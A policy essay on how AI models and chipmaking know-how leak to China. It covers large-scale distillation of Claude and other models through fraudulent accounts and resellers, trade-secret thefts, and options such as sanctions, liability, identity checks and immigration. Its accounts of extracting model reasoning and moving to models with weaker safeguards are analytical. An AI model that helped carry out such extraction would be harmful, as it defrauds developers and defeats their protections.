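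None of the thefts Toner lists involved a leading model's weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training material to American AI companies. Toner also cites a 2024 RAND study, which found many security improvements the leading labs could make immediately and others that would take years of investment.

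### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model made by Alibaba.

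Distillation is legal and common. Google distils its own large models into cheaper ones, and Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The dispute is about scale and permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access in China at all. Distillation copies less than stealing a model's weights does. It can shorten some stages of building a model, but the new model does not acquire all the original's abilities.

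### What American developers reported

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven developers and gave much larger figures.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
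|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | – | No count given |

The September counts total about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. Copying may not have grown that much, because the counts cover different periods and Anthropic had improved its detection by September. The developers mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, coding, and ability to use software tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen model. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers,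 and kept the replies for training.

OpenAI told Congress in a February letter that most of the adversarial distillation it had seen appeared to come from China, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model, and said such attempts did not come only from China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party summarises both disclosures.

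On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) since late 2024 (MeriTalk). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

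China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitment, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

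### How much the copying helped

The same official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation helps somewhat but is unlikely to be the main factor.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, pointed out that DeepSeek made one of China's best models although Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. This was a reasonable argument in July, but Anthropic has since reported 80 times as many in two weeks. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, objects on more technical grounds that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later from reinforcement learning, in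 which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results. However, Anthropic says some of the Chinese developers also used Claude at that stage, to grade answers or help build the training problems.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can considerably improve coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these developers collected. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its experiments do not show how much any particular Chinese model gained from distillation.

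The best evidence may come from what happens when copying gets harder. Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards at American companies. But Z.ai released a smaller model that month and says it performs as well as models about three or four times its size. The new restrictions on renting chips also began in November, so it will be hard to attribute further delays to either the safeguards or the restrictions alone.

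If distillation mainly helps followers, we would also expect a delay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's answers helps a company catch up, but that the company needs better methods of its own to overtake the rival.

### Bans, lawsuits and blacklists

Closing accounts is the quickest form of enforcement, but a fraudulent account is even easier to replace than a smuggler's shell company. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025, and almost eight times as many in the next six months. Distillers replaced closed accounts within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

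Firms that resell access are a better target. The House committee describes one wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. Just Security proposes sanctioning such firms, and the individual executives and engineers behind the campaigns, before the government moves to full sanctions on the Chinese developers.

Lawsuits may fail because American law may not treat a model's answers as property. Sokhansanj explains that copyright requires a human author, and that a company can hardly call an answer a trade secret if it sends it to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj thought the claim would be stronger if copiers had obtained the model's full private reasoning. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this in July, but in September Anthropic reported that several developers had obtained some of it. The law against computer fraud may fit better, because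 many of the accounts used false identities to get around a ban. Even so, American prosecutors could seldom arrest the defendants, who are mostly in China.

The US can blacklist a firm without arresting anyone. In April 2026 the House committee recommended that Congress direct BIS to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. A listing would make it harder for them to buy American chips, but it might do little to stop the copying. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was still running a large campaign against Claude about 17 months later.

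### What Washington has done

In a memorandum on April 23, 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. It promised to share information with American developers, work out good defences and explore ways to punish those responsible. IAPS objects that the memorandum did not specify the punishments and left out the link with chips. A developer that collects millions of answers still needs computing power to train a model on them.

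A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43 to 0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify foreign developers that distil American models without permission, and the firms that sell them access. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could impose sanctions. The bill would also create a voluntary system for developers to report attacks.

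The administration has relied more on accusations than on penalties. The State Department sent a cable naming three Chinese developers, and the security agencies followed in September. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Fear of retaliation may be one reason. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, and Just Security warns that Beijing could restrict exports of critical minerals again.

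Some lawmakers want to reduce Chinese developers' sales instead. A House bill introduced on October 1 would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained a similar ban for the Defense Department that also covered models other companies had distilled from Chinese ones. Such bans would cost Chinese developers some sales, but would apply even to those that had copied nothing.

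### Who should pay to protect a model

If someone stole a lab's weights, the lab would lose sales, but much of the harm could fall on others. A foreign military might use the model, or criminals might remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance of a theft each year, and a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and the rest of the country $9 billion. Better security would halve that chance for $300 million a year. It would reduce the country's expected losses, including the lab's, by $500 million a year, so it is worth buying. But the lab would save only $50 million a year, so it would not buy it.

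If the law made the lab pay for the other $9 billion of harm, the lab would buy the better security, provided that every theft was discovered. If only half were discovered, its expected saving would fall to $275 million, less than the security would cost. Liability could also discourage the lab from looking for intruders, just as it can discourage a chip seller from looking for past diversions. Required security standards, with outside inspections before any theft, would avoid both problems. Applying them to every leading lab would also prevent a careless competitor from saving time and money by skipping them.

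The opposing view is that labs already have strong reasons to protect their models, which are their most valuable property. In the example, a lab that expected a theft to cost it more than $6 billion would buy the better security without any law. Anthropic's response to distillation gives this view some support. In October 2026 it introduced safeguards that it says cut the reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. It accepted lost revenue, engineering costs and some disruption to honest customers, though no law required the safeguards. Zhou says that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences might reduce the need for the government to step in.

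But one lab's defences can drive copiers to another lab. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences. A legal duty on all these companies would serve the same purpose and stop the most careful company from losing customers to less careful ones.

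One such duty would be to verify the identity of paying users, as banks do. Janet Egan of CNAS has recommended this, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Explainer DeepSeek distillation and AI IP theft*, because it would help developers monitor and trace how customers use their models. Anthropic already demands identification from accounts that look suspicious. Checking everyone would make fraud more expensive but would inconvenience many honest customers. Even accurate screening can affect many people by mistake. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new detection system below 0.1 percent, but a system that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of 10 million honest accounts would still flag 10,000 customers.

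Sharing information would cost less. A reseller that one lab has banned may still have accounts with its competitors, which could close them if they knew of the ban. Toner says American labs already exchange some information about attacks, but their lawyers advise them to limit what they share in case the government accuses them of colluding. She wants the Justice Department to say clearly what antitrust law allows. She also wants Congress to consider removing legal obstacles to vetting and monitoring staff with access to valuable secrets. The House committee would also fund a national centre through which AI companies could share warnings.

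### When developers publish the weights themselves

Neither approach covers a developer that gives its weights away. Publishing weights is legal and can make commercial sense. Nvidia can sell more chips if more people run open-weight models themselves, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first such model in October 2026. Many Chinese developers also publish weights, so any ability they copy from an American model can spread to anyone who downloads their models.

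A government could restrict the publication of model weights, but Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that one country is unlikely to contain files that people can copy and run anywhere, and that restrictions may push users towards suppliers with less oversight. Published models also give distillers a lawful alternative to distilling closed ones. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. Better protection for Claude or GPT would still keep their newest abilities out of reach for a while, but Chinese developers could continue to distil models that others had published.

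## Expertise: engineers, know-how and trade secrets

Unlike a stolen AI model, which anyone with enough chips can run, stolen blueprints are rarely enough to run a chip factory, because making advanced chips depends on thousands of details that engineers learn at work. Governments that want to protect this knowledge therefore have to consider where engineers go and whom they teach.

### The Bucy report

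The idea that know-how matters more than products has been influential since the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). A panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, wrote the report for the Pentagon. Its four subcommittees, which studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors, all concluded that the United States should mainly protect design and manufacturing know-how.

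The panel reasoned that a buyer of a finished product can use it but learns little about making it, even by taking it apart. If the seller instead builds a factory, trains the staff and answers their questions for several years, the buyer can make many products and improve on them, and the seller can never take that knowledge back. The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how much they taught the recipient. Ready-to-run factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures came near the top, and ordinary product sales and trade fairs came near the bottom.

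This was an early structural argument, because the most effective transfers were deals that companies made openly for profit. The panel wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and examine these deals closely. At the time, officials received more than 200 licence applications a day, and the panel thought they spent far too much of their time on products. It also said officials should not rely on buyers' promises about how they would use the technology.

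The panel made exceptions for products with direct military uses and for "keystone" equipment, such as a machine that completes a production line. AI chips might fall under the first exception and the most advanced chipmaking machines under the second, so the report is a poor argument for selling either to China.

Three years later, *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), found that the approach was still far from being implemented. Some people welcomed it because they expected fewer controls, and others because they expected more. OTA warned that a list of critical technologies could not replace case-by-case decisions, and that other countries sold much of the same technology. Congress wrote the approach into law the same year, but the Pentagon's list grew to hundreds of pages, which defeated the aim of concentrating on a few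 technologies.

OTA also found that most Soviet industries that had imported a lot of Western technology were still about as far behind as they had been 15 years earlier. Imports may have replaced Soviet research. The Bucy panel, which had assumed that the Soviet bloc would learn quickly from Western firms, may have overestimated the danger. Its members also included executives of companies that would profit from easier product exports.

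Historians have not settled whether controls on knowledge worked. In *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), a discussion of a book on the subject, one reviewer complains that the book seldom identifies the most effective methods. Another replies that nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without them.

### The law on sharing knowledge

A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Under American law, theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage, a separate crime, carries up to 15, but prosecutors must prove that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

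Courts can't easily punish a company in China that receives stolen trade secrets. The US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) therefore lets the government impose sanctions on foreigners over significant thefts. King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government first used this power three years later, in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies.

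Export controls can apply even if nobody steals anything. Under the deemed-export rule, a company in California may need a licence before its staff explain a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague on a work visa. The rule exempts colleagues with green cards (permanent residence), published information and most basic research. BIS largely exempted deemed exports from its October 2023 chip controls, which spared American companies many applications for their own engineers. Officials can hardly monitor conversations inside a laboratory, so the rule depends on employers to control who has access to the technology.

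The October 2022 rule on "U.S. persons" covers green card holders as well as citizens. Companies responded quickly. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. American equipment makers withdrew engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory company, and YMTC reportedly asked its own American employees to leave.

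Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people left. There was no evidence for a widely shared post claiming that every American in China's chip industry had resigned overnight. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies just after the rule appeared. That gives some idea of how many executives might have had to choose, though many of them did work that the rule did not cover.

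Some Americans could keep their jobs by giving up their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022, but the company's report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. The rule probably worked best on people with homes and families in the United States. In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those employed by Chinese firms.

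### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. Prosecutors said he copied the material into a note-taking program and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, a Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer, and he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build a similar computing platform in China. Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023.

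In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge found that this showed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria called the theft itself "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

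Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year. He must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine of $25,000 according to Business Today, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Even with the larger fine, the total is about what he would have earned in 14 months at the $14,800 a month the Chinese company had offered him. Both sides are appealing. A career at Google is also a lot to lose, but the sentence will not deter many engineers who expect to make a fortune in China.

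The government could punish the companies without proving espionage. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus and three related firms, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). An investor that fears sanctions has a reason to ask where a founder got the technology.

Prosecutors have won espionage cases when the link to the state was clearer. A judge convicted Hao Zhang of stealing designs for wireless components from two American companies, Avago and Skyworks. Zhang and his partners had set up their business with the state-run Tianjin University. The Justice Department said he had also used Avago's secrets to obtain patents in his own name. He received an 18-month prison sentence.

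### TSMC, Samsung and ASML

The leak at TSMC went to a company in a friendly country. Chen Li-ming left the Taiwanese chipmaker for the local unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier. From 2023 to 2025, he repeatedly asked two former colleagues for details of TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometre, and they let him photograph the information, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used it to improve its etching machines and win TSMC's business. TSMC noticed the irregularities itself and filed a complaint in July 2025, and investigators began searches within three weeks, according to Taipei Times (2026).

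In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and four others to up to six. It also fined the Tokyo Electron unit about $4.8 million, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. The fine was only about 0.03 percent of the parent company's annual revenue. Tokyo Electron has promised stricter compliance and audits, but it probably worries more about losing TSMC as a customer than about the fine.

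Samsung's know-how reached CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking an older DRAM process to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer process, on which Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion). The prosecutors said a Samsung researcher had copied about 600 manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand before joining CXMT, which then used them to develop China's first DRAM of that generation.

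The leak could also matter for AI, because high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of, consists of stacked DRAM chips. Software that flags large downloads would not have detected the notebook.

ASML's case may have the greatest consequences. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are essential for making the best chips efficiently, and the Netherlands has never allowed their export to China. In December 2025 a Reuters investigation found that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. Some of them had recently retired from ASML and worked under false names. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The Bucy panel was right that taking a machine apart teaches little by itself, but former employees can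 explain what the parts are for.

| Know-how | Who received it | Punishment for individuals | Consequences for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI computing systems | Ding, who founded Zhisuan | Just under a year in prison | Sanctions on Zhisuan and its investor |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process | Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit | Up to 10 years in prison | $4.8 million fine |
| Samsung's DRAM processes | CXMT | Seven years for one manager at trial; ten more people charged | None announced by the courts |
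| ASML's EUV lithography | A laboratory in Shenzhen | None announced | None announced |

Prosecutors achieved the most when they could reach the suspects and evidence. They could do little about retired engineers already working in Shenzhen. Some of these engineers may have taken no documents, and although a company can own a design, it can't own an engineer's general skill or memory of which approaches failed.

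### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. One of its first cases was against the Taiwanese company UMC and its Chinese partner Fujian Jinhua, which was accused of using DRAM designs stolen from Micron. UMC pleaded guilty and paid $60 million, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. By then the charges hardly mattered to Jinhua's business, because BIS had put the company on the Entity List in 2018 and losing American equipment had ruined its plans.

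Other cases had little to do with stolen technology. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants by late 2021. Only about a quarter involved charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft, and almost a third accused researchers of offences such as hiding Chinese funding. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though many cases were still open and some defendants were in China. Prosecutors also lost or dropped several prominent cases against academics. They withdrew all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT professor, a year after his arrest.

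Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese descent. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that the initiative's name and the grouping of cases had created a harmful perception of bias.

The fear extended well beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent and reported in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had considered leaving the country, though worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. A Stanford research centre found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and that about two thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, better Chinese salaries and a growing number of Chinese scientists in America could explain much of the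 increase.

Even a small effect would be important. About 2,600 of these scientists left in 2021. If the initiative caused one in twenty of those departures, it drove out 130 people that year, compared with about 19 espionage and theft cases in three years. The numbers are not directly comparable, because most scientists who left probably knew no valuable commercial secrets. But they took their skills with them lawfully, so prosecutors could do nothing about the loss.

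More recent evidence suggests that most of the strongest AI researchers stayed in the United States despite the initiative. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did.

### Paying engineers to stay

Employers can compete with the offers that draw engineers away. Reuters found that the Shenzhen project advertised signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and Korean prosecutors said one former Samsung researcher received about $2 million from CXMT over six years.

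Suppose a company has 2,000 engineers with sensitive knowledge. Giving each of them $500,000 to stay would cost $1 billion, almost as much as Samsung spent on its process. If only 40 understand how the whole process fits together, paying those 40 would cost $20 million. The rival could then approach the other 1,960, but it would have to hire more of them to learn the same amount.

Companies usually pay such bonuses over several years, and employees lose the rest if they leave. This makes it expensive to quit for any reason, including to escape a bad manager or start a company. Bonuses also have no effect on people who have retired, unless the company keeps paying them as consultants. They might not have prevented the TSMC leak either, since the colleagues who helped Chen had not left.

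### Limiting job moves

A non-compete agreement stops an employee from joining a rival for a set period. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while paying their salaries. AI changes so quickly that much of what an engineer knows may be out of date after a year, but the engineer's skills may be too. Unpaid restrictions are even harsher on engineers.

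Noncompete agreements can backfire. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, and Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8 percent less often than inventors in comparable states. Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming later found that enforcement also encouraged inventors to leave for states that did not enforce the agreements. If similar restrictions in the United States or the Netherlands led engineers to look for jobs farther away, some might choose China, where a Western employer would struggle to enforce the contract.

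California has long refused to enforce most non-competes, and many economists think the free movement of engineers helped Silicon Valley grow. A narrower rule might forbid only moves to companies on the Entity List. Engineers would still be free to work for domestic competitors, but the rule would restrict where they can work even if nobody suspects them of anything. Taiwan already requires some people who work on government-funded key technologies to get permission before travelling to China.

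### Dividing up what employees know

A company can also give employees access only to what their jobs require. Ding's files covered chips, networking hardware and software, which is a wide range for one engineer. If a company divided a 600-step process equally among ten teams, a rival that hired from one team would learn 60 of the steps. Some engineers would still need to understand the whole process to fix problems between steps, and the company could watch their access more closely.

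Access rules slow work down. Engineers solve problems by looking at what other teams have tried, and an AI researcher who can't see a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it. The rules can also discriminate if companies apply them by nationality. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A company can reduce this risk by basing access on the job and monitoring everyone in the same way.

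### Making the hiring firm responsible

The Tokyo Electron case shows how this could work. The court fined the company for failures of supervision (The Online Citizen, *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip*, 2026), so better supervision could have protected it. An employer that might be fined for its staff's thefts has a reason to ask recruits not to bring files from their old jobs, to keep those recruits off competing projects at first, and to investigate if a salesperson suddenly knows a customer's secrets.

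Such fines only work on companies with something to lose in the country that imposes them. CXMT and a secret laboratory in Shenzhen have little reason to care about a Korean or Dutch fine, although sanctions or an Entity List designation can still hurt a company that needs foreign equipment. Strict liability could also make it harder for innocent engineers to find work, because a company that feared being fined for what a recruit remembered might avoid hiring from competitors, or avoid Chinese engineers altogether. A defence for employers that took reasonable precautions would help, as it would for sellers of chips.

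### Letting more of them stay

Easier immigration, by contrast, makes engineers less likely to take their knowledge to China at all. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Many engineers from China wait years for a green card and may lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs.

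A green card would also make them subject to the rule on U.S. persons, so they would need a licence to support an advanced Chinese chip plant. They could escape the rule by giving up the card, but that would be a larger sacrifice than letting a work visa expire.

The United States made a well-known mistake in 1955 when it deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom officials suspected of being a communist. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

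Admitting more engineers carries some risk, because a few may steal secrets or come under pressure from Beijing through relatives in China. Green card holders do not need a deemed-export licence, so the government would give up one chance to check them. Some American workers would face more competition for jobs, and China would lose people it had educated.

Immigration policy can't keep expertise from developing in China, either. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.
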